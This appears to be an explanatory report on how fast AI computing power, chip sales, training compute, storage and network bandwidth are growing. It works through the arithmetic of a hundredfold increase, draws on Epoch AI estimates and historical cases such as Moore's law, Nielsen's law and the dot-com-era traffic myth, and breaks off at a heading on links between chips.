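# Growth in computing power, bandwidth and storage: how it drives AI progress and what a hundredfold increase would make possible

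## The quantities involved and the arithmetic of a hundredfold increase

Artificial intelligence runs on computing power, bandwidth and storage. Computing power is the rate at which machines do arithmetic. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can move per second, whether between memory and processor, between chips or across the internet. Storage is the amount of data that can be kept. All three tend to grow exponentially, and AI has grown with them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth in computing used to train the most notable AI models at 4.1× a year since 2010.

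Forecasters like to turn such rates into a round number. Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, has talked of systems "50 times or 100 times more powerful" in about five years, according to eWeek's *Former Google CEO AI Warning*, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, expects a thousandfold increase in computing by the end of 2028. Whether a claim like this is plausible depends on what exactly grows a hundredfold. It could be:

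- The speed of one chip. By Suleyman's figures, Nvidia's leading AI chip went from 312 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 2,250 trillion in 2024, a little over sevenfold.
- The total stock of chips, in the world or at one company. OpenAI's computing capacity grew roughly 17× in the two years to the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.)
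- The amount of arithmetic that goes into training one model.
- The price of a given piece of AI work, which would have to fall to a hundredth. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at 13× in a year.
- The ability of the system, which is probably what most listeners take the phrase to mean, and which has no agreed unit.

Training compute and performance do not always increase together. In September 2024 the head of OpenAI's Japanese branch showed a chart in which a coming model, "GPT Next", improved performance by a factor of 100. OpenAI then explained that the chart was only illustrative, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* (2024) reported. If the factor had referred to training compute, it would have been normal, because OpenAI had historically increased that by around 100× for each whole-numbered GPT generation. GPT-5 broke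 this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

A hundredfold increase has no meaning on some scales of AI ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best score has been rising linearly by 14 points a year. One measure that can be multiplied is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A hundredfold increase would take a model from one-hour tasks to 100-hour tasks, or two and a half working weeks.

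### Processing, memory, links and storage

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides a computer into logic, memory and interconnect. The logic does the arithmetic, the memory holds the numbers, and the interconnect carries them back and forth.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. People often confuse the two. Epoch AI estimates that training the model Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need some 16,000 years to do the training, and 100,000 of them would need about two months. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes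 15 to 35 percent of peak for the main phase of training on a close relative of the H100. At a third of peak, the 100,000 chips would need nearly six months.

While an AI model runs, the chip keeps the model and its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The rest of the time, data stays in storage, typically flash. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) shows the trade-off between capacity and speed. One stack of the latest HBM holds 48 gigabytes and can deliver 1,638 gigabytes a second, while a flash card holds 4,096 gigabytes and delivers 4 a second. Reading the whole HBM stack takes about 0.03 seconds, and reading the whole card takes 17 minutes.

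The two also differ in latency, the delay before data or an answer arrives. HBM responds to a request in 10 to 100 nanoseconds, while a flash card takes tens of thousands of nanoseconds. Increasing bandwidth moves more data per second but does not necessarily make the first of it arrive sooner.

A hundredfold gain in one part of a computing system can speed up a job very little, because the parts depend on one another. *All About Rooflines*, part of the guide *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, explains that if a chip can calculate and move data at the same time, a job takes about as long as the slower of the two. A job that needs one second of arithmetic and half a second of data movement therefore takes about one second. If the arithmetic becomes 100 times faster, the job runs only twice as fast, because moving the data still takes half a second.

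Chip fleets contain many different models, so analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak computing speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Nvidia's H800, for example, counts as one full H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed as the H100, even though its connections are slower. Leaving out these factors can also understate growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown only 2.6×.

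### Training and inference

A model is a large collection of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the weights, for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. By convention it covers only the final run that produces the finished model, and leaves out the earlier experiments, which cost more. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found about 12 and 23 percent.

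Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. Language models read and write tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Ma and Patterson split inference into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it writes its answer one token at a time. In prefill, as in training, the chip does many operations with each number it fetches from memory, so arithmetic is usually the limit. In decode, the chip has to fetch the weights again for each new token and does few operations with each, so memory bandwidth is the limit.

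Operators partly get around this by answering many users in one batch, so that a single fetch of the weights produces a token for each of them. But each user also needs a separate KV cache, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out. This cache is the model's working record of the text it has read, and it grows with the length of that text. With many users or very long documents, the caches fill the memory and congest the link to it.

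A chip with 100 times the FLOP/s and the same memory might train models far faster but generate chat replies at nearly the old speed.

### From growth rate to waiting time

The annual growth factor, g, is the number by which a quantity is multiplied each year. After n years the quantity is g^n times as large. Setting g^n equal to 100 and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

years to 100× = ln(100) / ln(g)

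The number of years a quantity takes to grow a hundredfold is ln(100) divided by the natural logarithm of its annual growth factor. The numerator is always about 4.61. For growth of 2.5× a year, the denominator is 0.916, so a hundredfold increase takes 5.0 years.

A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so it takes about 6.6 times the doubling time. If a quantity doubles every nine months, that is about 60 months, or five years. A hundredfold increase is also two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so at 0.40 orders of magnitude a year it takes 2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 years.

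| Annual growth factor | Doubling time | Years to 100× | Growth after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 11.4 | 7.6× |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 5.0 | 98× |
| 3.4× | 6.8 months | 3.8 | 454× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 2.9 | 3,125× |

Each of the four rates is realistic for some quantity in AI. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar grows at close to the rate in the top row, and the training compute of leading language models grows at the rate in the bottom row. Growth of 49 percent a year means multiplying by 1.49 each year, and growth of 150 percent means multiplying by 2.5, not 1.5.

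For two measurements taken n years apart, g is the nth root of the later divided by the earlier. OpenAI's fleet grew 17× in two years, or about 4.1× a year, a rate that would reach 100× in 3.3 years. The company itself reports the fleet's electrical power, which grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over the same period. That is about 3.1× a year, which would reach 100× in 4.1 years. Measuring the same fleet in a different unit therefore changes the date by most of a year.

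Small errors in an estimated growth rate compound over time. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth in frontier training compute is 4× to 6× a year. Over five years, that range widens to between 1,024× and 7,776×, while the time needed for a hundredfold increase varies only from 2.6 to 3.3 years. When growth is fast, it is therefore safer to forecast when a quantity will reach a given size than how large it will be on a given date.

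The slower the growth, the more an error in the growth rate changes the estimated wait for a hundredfold increase. If the annual growth factor is estimated at 5, an error of 10 percent either way puts the wait between 2.7 and 3.1 years, while the same error on a factor of 1.5 puts it between 9.2 and 15.3 years.

Growth estimates often differ because they cover different scopes or periods, even when none of them is wrong. For AI chip capacity, Epoch AI has published growth rates of 2.3× a year for Nvidia's chips since 2019 and 3.3× a year for all major designers since 2022. Over five years, those rates compound to 64× and 391×.

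When several things improve at once, their growth factors multiply. Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, expressed as the computing that older methods would have needed. Suleyman cites research in which the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year. With physical computing growing 5× a year, effective compute grows 14× a year and reaches 100× in 1.7 years, while physical computing takes 2.9 years. Forecasters therefore have to state which of the two they mean. Suleyman also uses "effective compute" for the calculations a machine actually completes during training, as opposed to its rated peak.

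### Three uses of extra computing

A company with 100 times as much computing power can train a stronger model, let a model work longer on each problem, or serve more people.

For training, developers rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data or its training compute. Training compute does not have to grow at the same rate as a company's stock of chips. If final runs take a tenth of the research budget, a developer could cut back on experiments and raise its training compute several times over without buying more chips. A developer cannot keep doing this for long, but it can distort a growth rate measured over two or three years.

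Working longer and serving more people both draw on inference, and the demand there is a product:

inference FLOP = requests × tokens per request × FLOP per token

A hundredfold increase could serve a hundred times as many requests, or ten times as many with ten times as many tokens each. Extra requests are easy to spread over extra chips, but extra tokens on a single problem are harder to spread because the model writes them in sequence. This limits reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate "thoughts" before they answer. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds and one of 100,000 takes 33 minutes. Splitting the model across more chips helps up to a point, but the chips then have to exchange frequent small messages, and Ma and Patterson note that latency matters more than bandwidth for such messages. The company can also run many attempts in parallel,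 which uses the chips well but helps only if some attempt succeeds and someone can tell which.

A hundredfold increase in inference computing yields fewer extra tokens if the model also grows. Producing a token takes about two FLOP for every weight the model uses, one multiplication and one addition. A developer could use a hundredfold increase in training compute to train a model with ten times the weights on ten times the text. If every token uses all the weights, each one then takes ten times as much arithmetic, so a hundredfold increase in inference computing produces only ten times as many tokens, to divide between more users and longer tasks. Some designs reduce the arithmetic by using only a fraction of their weights for each token, though the full set still has to fit in memory.

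OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. If a company with an even split expanded its computing a hundredfold and kept the split even, research and inference would each grow 100×. If it instead gave four fifths of the new total to inference, inference would grow 160× and research 40×.

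## Measuring the growth of computing power

As of late 2026, published growth rates for AI computing power range from about 1.5× to 5× a year because they measure different things. At those rates, a hundredfold increase takes from about three years to more than eleven. Nearly all the figures come from Epoch AI, which keeps a large public database of AI models and uses company accounts to estimate chip sales.

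| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Years to 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 | 2.9 |
| Largest single data center | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 | 3.9 |
| All AI chips sold to date | 2.6× | 8.7 months | year to mid-2026 | 4.8 |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | 5.0 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 | 11.5 |

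The two rows on chips sold count computing power, not the number of chips.

The top row tracks the five language models with the most training compute at any time, and it is the row needed to forecast how strong the next model will be. Training compute at this frontier has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. Forecasting how many people AI companies can serve requires the rows on chip sales, which grow half as fast.

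The data center figure is based on only ten past observations, several of them of the same sites as they expanded. The record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, at Colossus 1 in Memphis, to 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in the same city. When Epoch AI randomly varied the estimated sizes and dates to reflect their uncertainty, the growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. Growth also comes in steps. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which two sites of about 3.5 million and 3.7 million would bring the record back to trend. The largest data center also may not be the largest training cluster, since a company can divide one site between jobs or link several sites for one job.

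Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. The estimated growth of 49 percent a year has a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. It averages two very different periods. Performance per dollar rose about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A longer comparison gives some support for the average, since Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also growth of 49 percent a year.

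A chip's price depends on who is buying it. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average purchase at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI bases the chip's price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer would probably pay more.

### What drives the growth in training compute

The compute of a training run is a product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × training time

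Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's estimates for frontier models since 2018: the number of chips grew about 1.7× a year, the length of training runs 1.5× and the speed of each chip 1.4×. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, more chips account for about 42 percent of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 32 percent and faster chips for 26 percent.

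Those three figures multiply to 3.6× rather than 5×, but they cover a longer period than the 5× figure and probably a wider group of models. When Epoch AI narrowed its breakdown from the ten largest models to the five largest, the share due to more chips rose from 40 to 48 percent. Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that training time has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. If chips also became 1.4× faster each year, reaching 5× would have required about 2.6× a year from more chips and better use of them. Nobody has measured that 2.6× directly; it is the 5× divided by the other two factors.

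Longer training runs are the source of growth most likely to stop contributing, because beyond about nine months a developer does better to wait for newer chips and methods. Without the 1.4× a year that longer runs contribute, training compute would grow 3.6× a year instead of 5×, and a hundredfold increase would take 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

The growth in training compute can also be divided into higher spending, which pays for more chips and longer runs, and better chips, which provide more computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49× annual gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2×, close to the measured 5×. By this estimate, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If spending on each frontier run stopped rising, a hundredfold increase in training compute would take more than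 eleven years at the current rate of hardware improvement.

Older estimates of cost growth are lower. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that costs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. They spread the price of the chips over their useful life and added the cost of energy and, in one version, staff. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts growth in training compute since 2010 at 4.4× a year and attributes most of it to increased spending.

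Company budgets have grown at a similar speed. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Annualized, the 2026 figure is about 90 times the 2023 total. OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, at about 3× a year.

Training compute is also growing faster than the world's stock of chips. The stock grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026, and longer runs multiply that by 1.4, for a total of 3.6×. For the largest runs to keep growing at 5× a year, the share of the world's chips used by each run would have to rise by about 1.4× a year, or the runs would have to use their chips more efficiently. A developer can increase a run's share for a while by taking chips from other work, but not indefinitely.

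### From Moore's law to *AI and Compute*

Before there were growth rates specific to AI, forecasters mostly used Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, a rate of 1.41× a year, which gives a hundredfold increase in about 13 years. The law describes the number of transistors, not their speed. But for decades smaller transistors could also switch faster without overheating the chip, so clock speeds rose and existing programs ran faster unchanged.

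Processor clock speeds stalled at a few billion cycles a second in the mid-2000s. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage much as they shrank the transistors, so faster clocks would have produced too much heat. Chipmakers instead used the extra transistors to do more operations in parallel. Although many ordinary programs gained little from this, it greatly sped up the training of neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers and so splits easily into parallel pieces.

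According to Human Progress, a website that publishes data on long-run trends, the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every 21 months (1.49× a year) before 2010 and has doubled about every six months (4× a year) since. The earlier rate is close to Moore's law and is roughly what better chips would deliver on a constant budget.

*AI and Compute*, published in 2018 by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, gave a much higher figure. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes less than two years. In the paper's chart, AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012.

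The trend did not last. AlphaGo Zero took roughly 2×10^23 FLOP to train. If training compute had kept growing 11.5× a year from there, training runs would have reached more than 10^31 FLOP by mid-2025. Grok 4, which came out then, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, tens of thousands of times less.

Part of the problem was that the estimate ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to play simulated games that generated its own training data, an unusual approach at the time. Epoch AI left it and its sibling AlphaGo Master out of its trend for frontier models because including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that growth slowed once training runs passed about 10^22 FLOP, because larger runs required large dedicated clusters. Measuring from AlexNet to Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra instead gives a very different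 rate of 5.3× a year, as Gemini used 100 million times as much compute 11 years later. Epoch AI's 2024 study of frontier models found similar growth of four to five times a year.

### Peak speed, number formats and missing runs

Most hardware figures use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet. Real speeds are lower for both training and inference. Denain and Wu assumed that training runs at 15 to 35 percent of peak. For inference, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that, in a check with the Chinese model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the throughput that Epoch AI's formula predicted.

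A shortfall like this distorts estimates of growth only if the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve changes over time. If every generation of chips reaches a third of its peak, peak speed and achieved speed grow at the same rate. Epoch AI found a slight upward trend in the fraction, about 1.1× a year, but from only 22 models, and left it out of the main breakdown. Any such gain is limited, because going from a third of peak speed to all of it would be a single threefold increase.

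Epoch AI also assumes that chips start operating three months after they are sold. When the stock is growing 2.6× a year, the total number of chips sold therefore exceeds the number running by about a quarter. Again, this changes the level but not the growth rate, unless the length of the delay changes.

Comparing chips using different number formats can distort the measured growth rate. A chip can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need less circuitry and data movement, so the chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, peaks at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The H100 peaks at about 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The H100 is therefore 3.2 times as fast when both chips use 16-bit numbers. Comparing the A100's 16-bit figure with the H100's 8-bit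 figure gives 6.3 times, because the change of format doubles the result.

Developers who can train in 8 bits instead of 16 do get the extra speed, but in the past a new format has taken three to four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI. The gain is also limited, because moving from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 yields about 4× in total and leaves little more to cut.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) compares all GPUs by their 32-bit speed, which keeps the comparison consistent but misses the faster formats that AI training uses. Epoch AI's price-performance measure instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts for half as much as a 16-bit one.

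The measured growth rate also depends on which chips are included. Heffernan cites a 2026 paper by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson on Nvidia's data center chips, in which 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years (1.62× a year) and 32-bit speed every 1.67 years (1.51× a year). In Epoch AI's data, which cover a wider set of AI chips over a longer period, 16-bit speed grows only 1.36× a year. At these two 16-bit rates, a hundredfold increase in chip speed would take 9.5 or 15 years.

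The main weakness in the data on training compute is that much of it is missing. Epoch AI can include only announced models whose compute it can estimate, and leading developers now publish few of the details. The largest run it lists is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the 5× trend has continued, the record in December 2026 should be near 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's compute. Such a run may have taken place without outsiders knowing, or growth may have slowed. Public data can't yet show which, so the 5× figure is more reliable for 2020 to 2025 than for the present.

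### Epoch AI's revision from seven months to nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3× a year. In October Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, also at Epoch AI, reported a doubling time of nine months, or 2.5× a year. The difference between the two estimates does not necessarily mean that growth slowed during 2026.

Both figures measure the same kind of thing, although the wording suggests otherwise. The January page described "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the stock of all chips in existence. Its method section shows that Epoch AI fitted the trend to the computing power sold in each quarter, and the October figure uses quarterly sales too. (The seven-month doubling of the largest data center is a separate measurement that happens to give the same number.)

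Sales of computing power and the total stock can grow at quite different rates. If sales have grown 2.5× a year for a long time, the stock also grows 2.5× a year. The latest year then accounts for 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold, and the latest two years for 84 percent. If next year's sales only matched this year's, sales growth would be zero, but the stock would still become 1.6 times as large. The distinction would matter a great deal after a sudden boom or slump, but it matters little in 2026, because the stock grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026, close to the rate for sales.

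What mainly separates the two figures is the period. January's trend started in 2022 and October's in 2024, and in between came the rush for Nvidia's H100 that followed ChatGPT. The January table shows sales of about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, an increase of 5.9×. One year at about 6× followed by two years at 2.5× averages out as follows:

(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3× a year

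A single trend line fitted to both the surge and the slower years after it gives 3.3×, which doesn't match the growth rate in either period. Most of the slowdown had happened by 2024, well before Epoch AI published either number.

A change in coverage may have raised the January figure a little further. Epoch AI's data on AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin in the first quarter of 2024, when those three supplied about a quarter of the computing power sold, according to its table. The table has no earlier data for them, so their addition looks like growth. Epoch AI expected the effect to be minimal because these makers accounted for less than 10 percent of production. That percentage fits their share of all chips sold up to that point, but the trend used quarterly sales. If the three had held a quarter of sales all along, the fitted rate would drop from 3.3× to roughly 2.9×, which is still within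 Epoch AI's original interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. Their share was probably smaller in earlier years, so the true correction is likely smaller too. The October figure avoids the problem because it uses data only from the first quarter of 2024 onward.

The choice between the two rates changes the forecast date of a hundredfold increase in quarterly sales by more than a year. The later rate is the better starting point because it doesn't depend on a repeat of 2023.

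It may not hold either. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Meanwhile, the computing power of the Google-designed TPUs that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of TPUs rose only about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones.

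## Measuring the growth of network bandwidth

Forecasters often confuse the bandwidth of two networks. The public internet connects users to data centers, and its speed affects which services can reach a home or a phone. Inside each AI data center, a separate network connects the chips, which affects how large a model a company can train and how quickly. Bandwidth in both networks is growing more slowly than AI computing power.

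| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Years to 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end home connection (Nielsen's law) | 1.5× | since 1984 | 11 |
| Median US home upload speed | 1.32× | 2022 to 2026 | 17 |
| Median US home download speed | 1.15× | 2022 to 2026 | 33 |
| International internet capacity | 1.23× | 2022 to 2026 | 22 |
| Link per chip within a server or rack | 1.41× | 2022 to 2024 | 13 |
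| Link between racks in a cluster | 1.22× | 2018 to 2025 | 23 |

### Nielsen's law

In 1998 Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in website usability, proposed that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50 percent a year. According to CircleID's *Nielsen’s Law of Internet Bandwidth*, Nielsen looked at his own connections and those of other heavy users, going back to a 300-bit-per-second modem from 1984. He measured growth of 53 percent a year up to 1998, which he rounded down, and 49 percent a year over the next decade. At 50 percent a year, speed grows 57× in ten years.

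Nielsen contrasted this with the popular version of Moore's law, in which computing power doubles every 18 months and so grows about 100× in ten years. A blog post of the same name, *Nielsen’s Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2021), lists his three reasons for the gap:

- Network upgrades are slow and expensive, because telecoms companies have to dig up streets and install equipment in hundreds of thousands of local exchanges.
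- Users gain less from a faster connection than from a faster computer. A page's loading time also depends on the rest of the internet and on the server at the other end.
- Each wave of new users includes more people with cheap, slow connections, which pulls the average down.

The last reason explains slow growth in the average connection, but Nielsen's law is about high-end users. The gap also depends on which version of Moore's law one uses. Moore's own figure of 41 percent a year is lower than Nielsen's. Home connections clearly grow more slowly than sales of AI computing power, which grow 2.5× a year.

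Whether the law still holds depends on who counts as a high-end user. A speed of 300 bits per second that grows 50 percent a year for 42 years reaches about 7.5 gigabits per second in 2026. GFiber (2026), formerly Google Fiber, sells a home plan close to that speed, at 8 gigabits per second for $150 a month. But Ziply Fiber's *50 Gig* announced a home plan of 50 gigabits per second in about 2023, a speed that Nielsen's law predicts for around the end of 2030. The plan cost $900 a month plus $600 for installation, according to Telecompetitor's *Ziply launches residential 50 gig service*, so few people are likely to buy it.

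The Ziply plan is six times as fast as GFiber's, but using it instead raises the average annual growth rate since 1984 only from 50 to 57 percent. Averaging over so many years can also hide a recent slowdown. If high-end speeds had followed the law until 2023 and then stopped rising, the average since 1984 would still be about 46 percent.

Nielsen's law describes the past four decades reasonably well, but it is weak evidence about the next five years because there are some signs of a slowdown. *Keeping Pace with Nielsen's Law* (Knittle, 2016) suggested that the fastest plans on sale had been growing closer to 60 percent a year. A few years later, the analyst firm Strategy Analytics concluded that top cable plans no longer grew even 50 percent a year, according to BizTechReports' *Fixed Broadband Traffic Growth Shows Signs of Slowing*. In May 2026, *T-Mobile Fiber vs. Ziply Fiber* (2026) still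 listed Ziply's plan as the fastest home service on sale, roughly three years after its launch.

### Average users, uploads and mobile networks

Speeds on ordinary connections are growing much more slowly. The median download speed across all US fixed-line providers was 316 megabits per second in early 2026, according to the speed-test data in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. That is 76 percent higher than four years earlier, or growth of 15 percent a year. OpenVault's *Upstream Ascending* (2026), which covers US cable customers, puts the average download speed that operators provide at 609 megabits per second, up only 7.2 percent in a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take 66 years.

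Upload speeds are much lower than download speeds but are rising faster. The median for all fixed lines tripled in the same four years, to 68 megabits per second, and OpenVault found that cable upload speeds rose 34 percent in a year, to 47 megabits per second. Part of this gain is one-time, because cable companies are giving uploads some of the frequencies they used to reserve for downloads. If OpenVault's growth rates for uploads and downloads both continued, uploads would be as fast as downloads in less than 12 years, well before upload speeds had grown a hundredfold.

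Faster connections do not necessarily carry much more data. The average household in OpenVault's data downloads 653 gigabytes a month, an average of about 2 megabits per second, or a third of one percent of what its connection could carry. Downloads per household grew 6.1 percent in the year to mid-2026, down from 13 percent the year before, while uploads grew 19 percent.

Ulm, Maricevic and Ranganathan (2022), in *Broadband Capacity Growth Models*, considered whether household demand for bandwidth is levelling off. In the 2010s use per subscriber doubled every two years (41 percent a year), a rate that would produce a 32-fold increase over ten years, but growth then slowed. One possibility they tested was an S-curve, in which demand grows exponentially at first, then linearly, and finally levels off. They suggested that demand might settle at about 25 megabits per second per home in busy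 periods, enough for two and a half ultra-high-definition video streams, unless something like virtual reality started another S-curve.

Total traffic grows faster than use per household because more people are coming online. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster, but fixed networks still carry most* (2025) estimates that fixed networks carried 7.3 zettabytes in 2025 and mobile networks 1.5 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Since 2021 fixed traffic has grown 16 percent a year and mobile traffic 19 percent. Ericsson (2026), which makes network equipment, reported mobile growth of 22 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but it expects growth to average only about 16 percent a year through 2032, a 2.4× increase in total. In 2025 mobile uploads grew faster than downloads at 43 of the 55 operators covered by Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile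 networks* (2026).

International links show similar growth. Brodsky (2026), in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*, found that their capacity and traffic had both grown by about a quarter each year since 2022. These figures leave out a rising share of traffic because the largest content and cloud companies run private networks that bypass the public internet. The largest content providers' networks are growing faster than these links.

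AI has had little effect on network traffic so far. At one mobile operator that Ericsson studied, generative AI's share of traffic rose fivefold in 18 months but only reached 0.31 percent. Even if AI traffic grew another tenfold and nothing else changed, the operator's total traffic would rise by less than 3 percent. The share is small because text needs little bandwidth. A chatbot writing 50 tokens per second sends roughly 2 kilobits of text per second, which a 1990s dial-up modem could have handled. Images and video need far more. AI users also upload relatively more data. At the same operator, uploads made up about 30 percent of AI traffic, while they typically make up 10 percent of all mobile traffic.

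### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies and investors relied on a much higher growth rate. In 1998 a US Commerce Department report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*, repeated an estimate by UUNET, a large internet carrier, that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5× a year. Others said it was doubling every three or four months, which is 16× or 8× a year. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that such growth proved the US supply of optical fiber could not keep up with demand.

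Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, showed that the claim was impossible. The US government had funded the internet's backbone (its main long-distance links) until the end of 1994 and had measured it well, so there was a reliable starting point of about 15 terabytes a month. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, worked forward from there:

1. Doubling every three months is 16× a year, or almost 17 million times in six years.
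2. By the end of 2000, the backbone would have been carrying about 240 exabytes a month (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).
3. Shared among 500 million users, a generous estimate for the time, that is about 1.5 megabits per second for each of them, day and night.
4. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28 kilobits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

The same calculation ruled out the fallback claim that network capacity, rather than traffic, had doubled every three months. Capacity would have had to equal more than 600,000 of the era's fast links running coast to coast, far more than the existing fiber could carry.

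Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated the real growth at about 100 percent a year, with a range of 70 to 150 percent. Much of their evidence was circumstantial because most carriers kept their traffic secret, which also helps explain how the myth survived. But the Swiss academic network SWITCH had good public data, which fitted their estimate. Traffic on its link from the United States grew a steady 88 percent a year from May 1996 to February 2001. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in late 1998, traffic rose above its trend only briefly, so congestion had not been holding back enormous demand.

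The myth had some basis, since traffic briefly doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but people kept repeating that rate for years after it had ended. The 2023 rush to buy H100s can distort estimates of AI chip trends in the same way.

Companies that believed the myth built too much capacity. A carrier that planned for two years of doubling every 100 days would have prepared for about 158 times its current traffic. At Odlyzko's rate, its traffic would have only quadrupled. Odlyzko argued in 2001, when the bubble in optical networking stocks was already bursting, that the myth had helped inflate it. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. UUNET's owner, WorldCom, followed in July, though accounting fraud played a large part in its collapse. Much of the new fiber lay unused for years.

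A network can be lightly used without being overbuilt. Capacity on the SWITCH link grew about 100× in less than five years while traffic grew 20×, and Odlyzko considered this an improvement because spare capacity makes a link respond faster. The mistake was to expect the spare capacity to fill and earn money within a year or two.

### Links between chips in a data center

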